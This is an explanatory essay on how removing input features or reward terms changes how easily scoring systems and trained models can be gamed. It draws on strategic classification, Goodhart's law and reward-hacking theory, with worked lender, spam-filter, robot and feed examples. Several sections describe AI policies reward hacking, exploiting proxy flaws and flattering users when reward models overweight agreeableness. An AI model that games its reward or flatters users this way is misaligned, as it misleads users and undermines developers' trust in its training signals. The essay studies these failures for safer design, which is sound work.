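# How reducing a model's input features or training signals changes how easily it can be gamed

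## Scores, inputs and gaming

A scoring system is a rule, usually learned from past data, that turns measured properties of a case, called *features*, into a number or a class. Spam filters score emails, lenders score applicants, and the companies that train chatbots score the chatbots' answers. Anyone who gains from a better score has a reason to alter the features. *Gaming* means altering them in a way that improves the score but not what the score is meant to measure. Designers often respond by dropping a feature, weakening its influence, or deleting part of the reward that trains a model. They also make these changes for other reasons, such as cost. The changes can make a system harder or easier to game, depending mostly on what the removed or weakened part did.

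Take a lender that predicts how reliably people repay, using the rule

$$\text{score} = 2 \times (\text{years of on-time payments}) + 1 \times (\text{open credit accounts})$$

and lends to anyone who scores 10 or more. Suppose that in the lender's old records people with more accounts did repay more often, perhaps because other banks had already vetted them. An applicant with three years of payments and two accounts scores 8. Another year of payments takes a year. Two more accounts take an afternoon, and they lift the score to 10 while leaving the chance of repayment where it was. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of research on people who respond to algorithms, uses extra credit cards as an example of gaming for the same reason.

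The two features differ in *manipulability*, meaning how easily the people being scored can change them. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model of this, in which the applicant picks the changes that maximise the score minus their cost. If changing a feature by $a$ costs $\tfrac{1}{2}ha^2$, and the feature has weight $\theta$ in the score, the best change is $a = \theta/h$, which raises the score by $\theta^2/h$. Suppose $h$ is 0.5 for accounts and 20 for the payment record. The applicant then opens two accounts and barely changes the payment record, and the score rises by 2.2 points, of which 2 come from the accounts. If the weight on accounts is halved, the applicant opens one account instead of two, each account adds half as much to the score, and the inflation from accounts falls from 2 points to 0.5. Shrinking a feature's weight can therefore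 remove much of the inflation that dropping the feature would remove.

Economists described this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In 1975, Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government uses them for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark, and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) briefly traces this history. In its usual modern form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it.

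Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally. The payment record in the example is still a decent measure after the lender publishes its rule. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where optimising the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. Harm is more likely when the distribution has a long tail, meaning that in rare cases the two differ enormously.

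It also matters why a measure stops tracking its goal. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains them plainly. In *regressional* Goodhart, the correlation is imperfect: a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets tall players who are not the best ones. *Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. In *causal* Goodhart, someone raises the measure without affecting the goal, as with the extra accounts. In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with other aims exploits the designer's reliance on the measure. Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if the measure equals the goal plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a higher measure still raises the goal, though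 by less than the measure suggests, so such noise alone cannot explain a fall in the goal.

### Who does the gaming

An *evasion attack* alters an input at the time of use so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. Tampering with the classifier's training data is a different attack, called poisoning. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spammer writing "cheap" as "che@p" to evade a filter. The spammer looks for the smallest change that brings the email under the filter's threshold, but the email must still do its job. If its job is to deliver a link to malware, removing the link would defeat the purpose of sending it.

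Applicants and firms face a published rule, or one they can work out. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant sees it and may change the input, at a cost, before Jury applies the classifier. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will change the input to turn a rejection into an acceptance if the change costs less than 2. In the paper's example of school admission, the number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school, but books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread ones. Keeping the rule secret gives limited protection, because the rule may leak and outsiders can often infer it from the decisions.

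Choosing which features to remove is different in this setting than for spam, because many of the people being scored deserve to pass and the designer should welcome some of the ways they respond. A student can raise an application's score by switching schools for a better class rank or by studying harder. Podimata distinguishes *causal* features, which change the real outcome when someone changes them, from *proxy* features, which do not. Firms also respond to rules. American insurers whose government payments depend on their patients' risk scores report more diagnoses, and more severe ones.

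The remaining party that can game a score is a *policy*, the model or agent that training adjusts towards higher reward. Nobody has to intend the gaming, because if a flaw in the reward makes high scores easy to reach, training will tend to find it. *Reward hacking* is when a policy gets high reward in ways that do not serve the real objective, or that harm it. The measured reward is the *proxy*, and what the designer wants is the *true reward*.

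For chatbots the proxy often comes from preference training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect human judgements on pairs of answers to the same prompt and use them to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a single number $r$. Under the standard formula, the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Finally, the developers score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. They usually subtract from the score a penalty for drifting from the starting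 model, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Current training also uses other signals, such as judgements by AI models and automatic checks on mathematics and code.

None of these signals captures everything the developers want. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), reward models learn to favor an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, AI judges pass on their own blind spots, and a checker that looks only at the final answer cannot distinguish a derivation from a lucky guess. An applicant has to spend money or effort to game a score, but a policy is limited only by the drift penalty and whatever else the reward counts. The features easiest for a policy to game are therefore those that training can shift easily, which probably include length but not correctness on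 hard questions.

### What there is to cut

The simplest way to reduce a model's inputs is to drop a feature and refit the model without it. A milder method is *regularisation*, which penalises large weights during training. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights, which shrinks them all towards zero but usually leaves none at exactly zero. The lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, which shrinks the weights and sets some to exactly zero, dropping those features from the model.

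Images and text rarely come with a list of features to delete, so a designer can instead compress the input, for instance by storing an image with fewer shades, or mask part of it. The designer can also change the model's internal representation, the list of numbers a neural network computes from its input before it produces a score. If some direction in the representation, given by a unit vector $u$, tracks a property such as text length, the designer can replace a representation $v$ with $v - (v \cdot u)u$. This projects the direction out, so a final layer that computes a weighted sum of the numbers can no longer use it. Traces of the property may survive in other directions.

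All of these affect what the score can depend on. A designer can also remove part of the objective itself, since rewards are often sums of terms, such as one for finishing a task and another for avoiding damage. More generally, a designer can remove any *training signal*, which is anything that changes a model's parameters during training.

Most feature cutting has nothing to do with gaming. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, give three reasons for it: better predictions, cheaper and faster ones, and a clearer view of the process behind the data. When they wrote, geneticists were trying to tell cancer patients from healthy people with 6,000 to 60,000 measurements each and often fewer than a hundred patients, so some pruning was hard to avoid. Selection methods fall into three families:

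- *Filters* rank features by a statistic, such as their correlation with the outcome or the information they carry about it, mostly without regard to the model that will use them.
- *Wrappers* train the actual model on different subsets and compare results. In recursive feature elimination, a common wrapper, the designer repeatedly trains the model and discards the weakest features. The repeated training makes wrappers expensive.
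- *Embedded* methods select during training, as the lasso does.

Some filters also penalise redundancy. *Orthogonal variance decomposition based feature selection* (2019) describes methods that prefer features correlated with the target but not with each other. This is reasonable if the aim is a compact model, but apparently redundant features can be useful even without an opponent. Guyon and Elisseeff show that averaging two independent measurements of the same thing cuts the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Redundant features also help against an opponent, because a spammer who disguises one telltale word still has to deal with the others. Zhang and colleagues point out that traditional selection in all three families optimises accuracy, or a proxy for it, and ignores attacks.

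### Levers and terms

Removing the number of accounts from the lender's rule eliminates one way to fake the score, because borrowers no longer have a reason to open accounts just to improve it.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot whose owner values a clean attic, a clean bedroom and a clean kitchen at one point each. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic earns 1 and cleaning both other rooms earns 0, although the owner would much rather have the two rooms clean. Leaving the bedroom and kitchen out of the reward removes the robot's incentive to clean them, but it doesn't remove a way to game the reward, because nobody was faking clean kitchens. Omitting a room does not always create this conflict. If the reward omits only the kitchen, a worse set of clean rooms never scores strictly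 higher than a better set.

Removing one input can make a score both harder to game and less accurate. Suppose a lender's scoring rule includes self-reported income. Applicants can inflate the figure, so dropping it removes one way to game the score. But income affects whether someone can afford the loan, and if nothing else in the rule tracks that, the score stops reflecting it. An applicant who finds a better-paid job would not score any higher. Answer length in a reward model is similar. A policy can pad its answers, but thorough answers to hard questions are often longer than thin ones, so length also carries some information about quality. In some experiments, after designers removed one bias, training pushed the policy toward a different one.

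Spam filters use some features that spammers can exploit and others that constrain them. Words typical of honest mail lower an email's suspicion score, and a spammer can add them. Words typical of spam raise the score, so a spammer has to avoid or disguise them, but no longer needs to once they are deleted from the filter's dictionary. Removing features therefore probably makes a filter easier to game in some cases and harder in others, and experiments on spam filters do conflict.

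The word "compression" can blur the difference between reducing a model's inputs and reducing its training signals. Compressing an image removes detail from the input, which might deprive an attacker of a place to hide a change. Wang and colleagues use the word for reducing many human aims to one reward. A valid proof and a fabricated one may then get the same score, in which case the reward does not favor the valid proof.

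### How researchers measure gaming

The usual measure of how well a classifier resists attackers is *hardness of evasion*, the smallest change that gets a malicious input past the classifier, averaged over malicious inputs. It is the mean of $c(x^*, x)$, where $x$ is the original input, $x^*$ is the nearest version that passes, and $c$ is the distance between them. When features are either present or absent, $c$ is usually the number of changes. For example, suppose a filter checks for ten suspicious words and blocks any email containing six or more of them. A message containing all ten needs five changes to pass. If the filter checks for only the three most predictive words and blocks any email containing two or more, the same message needs only two changes, even if the shorter list is just as accurate on ordinary mail.

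A related measure, *weight evenness*, runs from 0, when one feature has all the weight, to 1, when all features have equal weight. The lender's weights of 2 and 1 give two thirds. Dropping the accounts by setting their weight to zero lowers the figure to 0, which looks like a loss of security even though it removes the only feature that was easy to fake. Evenness ignores how hard each change is to make, and so does a plain count of changes. Such measures suit a spammer, who can change one word about as easily as another, better than they suit a loan applicant.

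For people and firms, researchers can use *post-manipulation error*, the score's prediction error after everyone has responded to it. Kaur and colleagues define it as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta^\top (X + a^*) + b - Y)^2\big]$$

where $X$ is the honest features, $a^*$ the best response, $\theta$ and $b$ the weights and the constant in the rule, and $Y$ the true outcome. Go back to the lender and suppose the score was right on average before anyone responded. Each applicant's gain of 2.2 points adds 2.2², or about 4.8, to the ordinary squared error. Dropping the accounts removes nearly all of that if the weight on payments stays at 2, but the lender loses whatever the accounts honestly predicted. The cut pays only if that loss is smaller. In so simple a model the lender could also just subtract 2.2 points from everyone, which stops working once faking is cheaper for some applicants than for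 others.

For a policy, the comparison is between proxy reward and true reward as training goes on. The difficulty is that true reward means human judgement, which is expensive to collect at every step. Gao and colleagues got round this by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and they then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell. When the policy generated $n$ answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest, the gold score followed

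$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. This peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value by $d = \alpha/\beta$. The set-up makes the curve cheap to draw, but it counts only the proxy's departures from the gold model. A fault that the gold model shares with the proxy would not show up, however obvious it was to a person.

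Where reward hacking begins on such a curve depends on the definition. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, and very few proxies are unhackable by that definition. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set a less strict standard. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, as average speed correlates with short commutes when people drive normally, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. If the starting policy is the base policy, a policy between $\alpha/2\beta$ and $\alpha/\beta$ on the curve above has not hacked its reward by this standard, although its true reward is already falling. A comparison of a full reward model with a reduced one therefore needs the starting point and the peak as well as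 the final score.

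## Theory: leaving out something that matters

The robot that earns points only for a clean attic neglects the other rooms. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves a general version of this. In its model, the world has $L$ attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. The person can describe only $J$ of the attributes to a robot, so the robot maximises a proxy that depends on those $J$ alone. Resources are limited, so only states $s$ with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C(s)$ measures how much a state uses up and rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

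Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot's optimisation settles anywhere, it settles where every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value. Suppose it settled with one of these attributes above that value. Lowering the attribute slightly would free resources that the robot could use to raise an attribute the proxy counts. This would increase the proxy score, so the optimisation had not settled. They acknowledge that the result may be harmless. For example, the owner may not mind if the kitchen can get no worse than slightly dusty.

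The paper's example is a feed of recommended posts with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers reward revenue and engagement. In the plot, utility rises, levels off and then falls.

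The paper doesn't calculate the final utility, but it can be worked out if no attribute can fall below zero. A proxy that sums $J$ attributes is then highest when each of them equals $10/\sqrt{J}$ and the others are zero, which makes total utility $10\sqrt{J}$.

| Attributes in the proxy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility at the proxy's optimum | 10 | 14.1 | 17.3 | 20 |

Whether 14.1 is a loss depends on the starting point. Suppose the feed starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The robot can then pass through the ideal state, 5 of each, and still end at 14.1, which is worse than where it started. If the feed had started with 10 of diversity and nothing else, optimizing the same proxy would have raised the total from 10 to 14.1.

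The weights matter as well as the number of attributes. If the designers add well-being to the two-attribute proxy but give it ten times the weight of the others, total utility falls from 14.1 to 11.9, because nearly everything goes into well-being. Deleting that term would raise total utility, even though people want well-being.

### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which omitting an attribute from a proxy can lower utility without limit. For every level of utility $u$, however low, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least $u$ must be *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than $u$. If this condition holds, fully optimising any incomplete proxy brings utility down to any chosen $u$ or lower, provided that an omitted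 attribute's minimum possible value is low enough. Conversely, if compactness fails, fully optimising at least one incomplete proxy need not lower utility that far.

The argument is similar to the first theorem's. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy score among those worth at least $u$. From that state, the robot can still raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute and raising a counted one. Any state with a higher score is worth less than $u$, so a robot that keeps improving its score must end up in such a state.

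The feed example does not strictly meet these conditions, although the paper says it does. Squares grow again below zero, so pushing diversity to −5 would use up resources instead of freeing them. The constraint $e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + e^{s_3} + e^{s_4} \le 4$ does meet them, with utility still the plain sum. The best state is then zero for every attribute. Suppose the proxy counts two attributes and the floor for the other two is −10. The counted attributes rise to about 0.69 each, the others drop to −10, and total utility is −18.6. Lowering the floor to −100 reduces the total to −198.6 and raises each counted attribute by less than 0.0001. The robot still makes this trade because its score leaves out the two attributes that fall.

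The theorem does not apply if attributes trade at a constant rate without limit. Suppose utility is the sum of the attributes and the constraint caps that sum at 100. A robot that ignores diversity then converts each unit of it into a unit of revenue, and utility stays at 100. Trades start to lower utility when each extra unit of revenue is worth less than the last, or requires giving up more diversity. A high minimum for the omitted attribute also limits the damage, for example where a law or a separate system protects that attribute.

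Improving one attribute may also improve another. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. If checking sources makes an answer both more accurate and easier to verify, rewarding accuracy also improves verifiability to some extent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude the most favourable cases by assuming that increasing any attribute uses up resources.

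### Paying for part of the job

Economists had studied the same problem in workplaces. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages even when they could measure output and workers would respond to bonuses. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores, where opponents feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the tests. Teachers could also cheat. In 1989 one in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

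In a simple case of their model, a teacher divides attention between a tested task, $t_1$, and an untested one, $t_2$. The school sees only a noisy measure of the first and pays a bonus $\alpha$ per unit of it on top of a salary $\beta$. The teacher's payoff is

$$\alpha t_1 + \beta - c(t_1 + t_2) - \text{(a charge for risky income)}$$

where the cost $c$ depends only on total attention. An extra hour costs the teacher the same whichever task it goes to, but only one task pays. With any bonus above zero, the untested task therefore gets nothing. With no bonus, the teacher works for as long as the work is agreeable and has no reason to prefer either task, so the school can simply ask for a sensible split. A fixed wage can then beat a bonus, though only if teachers would do a fair amount of work without one.

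Holmström and Milgrom show more generally that an employer should reward a task less strongly when competing tasks are harder to measure. They note that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by cutting the rewards for competing tasks. Cutting those rewards removes a signal to protect work that the employer cannot measure. Holmström later advised, as MIT Sloan reported, "Don't incentivize competing tasks." His example was Wells Fargo, where employees who were paid bonuses for the number of accounts they opened created fake ones.

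Employers can also divide tasks between workers by how easily the tasks are measured. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A developer could similarly train separate models for the two kinds of task, or reward one model only on tasks where the score is reliable.

The comparison with teachers probably fits a language model that already follows instructions better than it fits a policy that starts from random behaviour. The language model does many unrewarded things tolerably well before reward training begins, so a weak reward leaves useful behaviour in place, while a random policy has none to preserve.

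### Predicting what a model will neglect

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI systems. Its first four axioms are mild: quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers fewer of them, training changes behaviour in response to the evaluation, and effort is limited. The argument also relies heavily on a further assumption, that a trained model behaves as if it were maximising a blend of its evaluation and the designer's real goal. If $w_i$ is the true value of dimension $i$ and $r_i$ is its weight in the evaluation, the model acts as if the dimension were worth $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$, where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour. For a dimension that the evaluation misses, $r_i$ is zero and only $(1-\lambda) w_i$ remains.

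Dividing by the true value gives what Wang and Huang call the *distortion index*:

$$D_i = \lambda \frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1 - \lambda) \ \text{ if evaluated}, \qquad D_i = 1 - \lambda \ \text{ if not.}$$

The paper proves that the model puts less effort than it should into the dimensions that the evaluation misses. It also proposes calculating the index before deployment, since developers can inspect a reward model in a way that a school cannot inspect its incentives. For instance, if human judges overrate pleasant answers, the index for pleasing the user is high, and the theory predicts that the model will flatter the user.

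An example with invented numbers shows how reliable the index is. Suppose accuracy, agreeableness and candour about uncertainty are each worth 1. The reward model gives accuracy a weight of 1.4 and agreeableness a weight of 3, but does not measure candour. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the indices are 1.2, 2 and 0.5. Suppose also that quality grows with the square root of effort and the model has 90 units of effort to divide, ideally 30 to each.

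| Change to the evaluation | Effort on accuracy | Effort on agreeableness | Effort on candour | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 63.3 | 4.0 | 14.7 |
| Drop agreeableness | 66.8 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 15.0 |
| Cut its weight from 3 to 1.4 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Drop everything | 30 | 30 | 30 | 16.4 |

In the first row, the index ranks the three dimensions correctly, but it does so reliably only if they are equally valuable and respond equally to effort. Wang and Huang also state that a rewarded dimension gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1. That is wrong in this example, where accuracy has an index of 1.2 but gets 22.8 units instead of 30 because agreeableness takes so much of the budget. The threshold depends on all the dimensions together and is about 1.38 here.

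In the other rows, dropping an overweighted dimension improves true quality slightly, even though the evaluation then covers less, and reducing that dimension's weight improves it more. The last row is an artefact of the blend: with no evaluation left, the model follows the designer's real goal only because the formula assumes that this goal is what remains. This is an implausibly perfect version of the fixed-wage case.

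This matters for Wang and Huang's claim that reward hacking grows without bound as agents gain tools. Their fifth axiom is that an agent with $T$ tools has at least $T + \alpha T(T-1)/2$ dimensions of quality, because tools interact in pairs and a fraction $\alpha$ of the pairs needs checking. If $\alpha = 0.2$ and an evaluation team can cover two dimensions per tool, the team can cover all 19 dimensions for an agent with 10 tools, but only 200 of 1,090, or 18 per cent, for an agent with 100. In general, coverage tends to zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

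The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the fraction of interacting pairs stays constant as tools multiply, that each interaction needs its own test, and that budgets won't grow fast enough to cover those tests. Wang and Huang argue for these assumptions without proving them. The last step, from falling coverage to worsening behaviour, requires distortion to rise whenever coverage falls, but the table shows that this doesn't always happen in their own model. They also concede that effort on an evaluated dimension can improve a related one that isn't evaluated.

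Wang and Huang give a weak answer to another objection, that a single score for the whole task might capture the interactions without listing them. They reply that one number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, which would leave nearly everything uncovered. By that count, every ordinary reward model covers one dimension, yet the reward model in their own flattery example weighs two.

Nobody seems to have tested the index properly. Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) built a version of the index into a software library for inspecting reward models, and proposed a good test but has not run it. The test is to deliberately leave one dimension out of a reward model's training, calculate the index, train a policy against the model and see whether the dimension the index predicts is the one that gets worse. Nadaf's version also differs slightly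 from Wang and Huang's, because it measures how well a set of test probes covers each dimension.

### When an incomplete proxy does little harm

All these results assume a fixed proxy and strong optimisation, and designers can change both. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. If the designer rewards the $J$ most sensitive attributes, small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility. In the feed example, the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. If revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two attributes start at 7, the designer should therefore reward revenue and engagement until they reach 5, then stop.

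That guarantee assumes that the robot never destroys anything for no purpose and that it works slowly enough for people to react. Without the first assumption, it could destroy an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately.

The robot could instead hold every unmentioned attribute fixed, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Combining the two ideas gives the strongest result in the paper. The designer rewards only the most and the least sensitive attributes, freezes the rest, and repeats. In the feed, balancing revenue against diversity brings both to 5 and the total to 18. Doing the same with engagement and well-being brings the total to 20, the best possible. A proxy that covers half the goal at any one time thus reaches the optimum. But the robot must avoid affecting things that nobody has described to it,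 and the designer must know how much a small change in each attribute is worth. A designer who knew that much might have been able to write a complete proxy from the start.

Limiting optimisation asks less of the designer. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, first show why a fixed proxy is risky for a very capable agent. They prove that a safe one must carry at least

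$$\frac{1}{p}\, D(v \,\|\, q)$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $p$ is the best average chance that such an agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, $v$ is the expected reward that counts as safe, and $q$ is slightly more than the expected reward from pursuing an arbitrary goal. $D$ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $v$ and $q$.

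Whether the required amount is prohibitive, as Marklund and colleagues say, depends heavily on the inputs to the bound. With $v = 0.5$, $q = 0.01$ and $p$ at one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or under 300 megabytes, which is small compared with the data developers use to train language models. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger figure by assuming that describing one safe outcome takes terabytes and that a designer needs millions or billions of such descriptions. The theorem also assumes that learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. A second version lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them.

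They then prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, for any amount of information above zero, there is a proxy and a degree of optimisation that let an agent do better than the best it could do knowing nothing. The agent maximises expected proxy reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from that baseline, much as in chatbot training. The theorem does not give a way to find the right degree of optimisation.

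Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's work on correlated proxies gives a more usable limit. Suppose proxy and true reward have correlation $\rho$ under the base policy, and measure both in standard deviations. If a new policy raises the proxy by $g$, the true reward changes by at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one. For a gain of one standard deviation, the guarantee stays positive while $\chi^2$ is below $1/(1-\rho^2)$. That is 2.8 for a correlation of 0.8 and 1.6 for a correlation of 0.6. If cutting a feature lowers the correlation, the policy cannot safely move as far. If the cut raises it, perhaps because the feature was mostly noise, the policy can move further.

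A proxy that looks nearly right can still lead to the worst possible behaviour when optimisation is unlimited. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states: a common state worth 0, an intermediate step worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount. The agent waits a long time in the common state before it can reach the intermediate step, and it returns to the common state after each visit to the goal. If the goal is worth 200 and the wait averages 100 moves, going round the circuit earns about 1.95 per move. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of 10 for the intermediate step, a twentieth of the value of the goal. The agent can then earn 10 per move on the proxy by staying at that step, compared with about 2.1 for the circuit, but its true reward is −1 per move, the lowest possible. Removing the proxy's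 reward for the step, so that it counts for 0, restores the right behaviour.

Other theorems leave out the agent and describe what happens when someone selects cases with ever higher proxy scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that a long tail in the proxy's error makes harm more likely, but according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selection stays useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that the relationship between goal and error also matters. In one of its examples, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large where the goal is low, so strict selection drives the goal towards its minimum.

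They also study the case where the goal and the error are both normally distributed, and the result is mostly reassuring. If the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising with the selection threshold, even though the correlation between goal and proxy among the selected cases tends to zero. Their formula also gives a simple test for omissions. Suppose the goal is $A + B$ and the proxy is $A$ alone. Selecting for higher $A$ raises the goal unless $B$ falls, on average, by at least one unit for each unit that $A$ rises.

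That test assumes that revenue trades off against diversity at a constant rate, but in the feed the rate rises as revenue grows. When revenue is 1 and diversity is 7, a small increase in revenue reduces diversity by one seventh as much. When both are 5, it reduces diversity by the same amount, and when revenue is 7 and diversity is 1, by seven times as much. Data from the early stage, when revenue is still low, would make a revenue-only proxy look safe.

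## Theory: leaving out something easy to fake

Although a robot whose reward omits community well-being will sacrifice it, leaving out a feature can help when people can change that feature without changing anything the designer cares about. Researchers in *strategic classification*, which grew out of the game between Jury and Contestant, look for rules that still work after people respond to them.

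In one case that Hardt and colleagues found, every profile has a price, and moving to a more expensive profile costs the difference. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. Two applicants whose profiles have the same price can afford the same new profiles, so under any rule, if one can get accepted, the other can too, however different their prospects are. The designer may as well score each profile by its price, and then only has to choose a cut-off.

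Suppose that acceptance is worth 2 more to a borrower than rejection, that a year of on-time payments costs the borrower 1.5, and that an account costs 0.05. The lender's best rule then gives payments a weight of 1.5 and accounts a weight of 0.05. A feature that costs nothing to change gets no weight, even if it predicted repayment perfectly in the old records. The lender uses those records only to set the cut-off. To accept everyone whose honest score is above 6, it should set the cut-off at 8, because everyone within 2 points of the cut-off will raise their score to reach it. This means that good borrowers with an honest score of 7 also have to bear the cost of raising their scores.

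This is about the strongest case for ignoring easily faked features, but it assumes that applicants can offset the effort of raising one feature by lowering another. A borrower would have to be able to trade some years of payment history for more accounts. Hardt and colleagues also proved that without some such structure, finding a rule very close to the best one is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

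### Weights and costs in a linear score

In a linear score, predictive value matters as well as cost. Kaur and colleagues write the cost of changing the features by amounts $a$ as $\tfrac{1}{2}a^\top H a$. The diagonal entries of the matrix $H$ are separate costs like those in the lender example, and the other entries let one change make another cheaper or dearer. An applicant maximises $\theta^\top a - \tfrac{1}{2}a^\top H a$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\theta - Ha = 0$, so the features move by

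$$a^* = H^{-1}\theta$$

and the score rises by $\theta^\top H^{-1}\theta$. The rise is the same for every applicant, because it depends only on the weights and the costs. The post-manipulation error is then

$$(\theta - \theta^*)^\top \Sigma\, (\theta - \theta^*) + (b + \theta^\top H^{-1}\theta)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

Here $\theta^*$ contains the weights that predict best on honest data, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. The first term is the accuracy lost by using other weights. The second is the inflation that remains after the designer adds the constant $b$, and $\sigma^2$ is noise that no linear rule can remove. Features and outcomes average zero, so the best constant on honest data is zero.

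A designer who knows the costs can keep the honest weights and set the constant to $b = -\theta^{*\top}H^{-1}\theta^*$, which makes the first two terms vanish. The lender did this by subtracting 2.2 points from everyone. It works however easy some of the features are to fake, so in this model dropping a feature can help only if the designer doesn't know the costs or isn't allowed to set the constant.

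Kaur and colleagues start by restricting what designers can do. Large institutions rarely rebuild a scoring formula from scratch. They fit a standard regression to honest data, choose which features to include, and perhaps add a ridge penalty. For example, Medicare, the American public health insurer, has dropped some diagnoses from the formula that it uses to pay private insurers. Such a regression sets the constant as if nobody will respond to the formula. By the paper's first theorem, no choice of features and penalty can then beat the best rule with a constant of zero. That rule may fall short of the true optimum, but by at most $(\theta^{*\top}H^{-1}\theta^*)^2$, which is about 4.8 for the lender.

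### What dropping a feature gains and loses

The second theorem concerns a designer who keeps a set of features $S$ and picks the best ridge penalty for it. Compared with the best zero-constant rule on all features, the extra error is at most

$$-\big(\Gamma(\text{all}) - \Gamma(S)\big) + L_{\text{pred}}(S) + C_H(S)\,\delta_H(S)^2.$$

The bracket is the *manipulability gain*. $\Gamma(S)$ measures the loss that gaming causes when the designer uses only $S$. It is the smallest possible sum of the accuracy lost by moving the weights away from the best honest fit on $S$ and the squared inflation that remains. Dropping an easily faked feature usually reduces $\Gamma$.

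$L_{\text{pred}}(S)$ is the *predictive loss*, the information in the dropped features that the remaining features can't recover. The last term is the *heterogeneity gap*. Ridge regression applies the same penalty to all features, while the ideal rule would shrink the weights on easily faked features more than the others. $\delta_H(S)$ measures how much the features in $S$ differ in how hard they are to fake, and it is zero when they are all equally hard.

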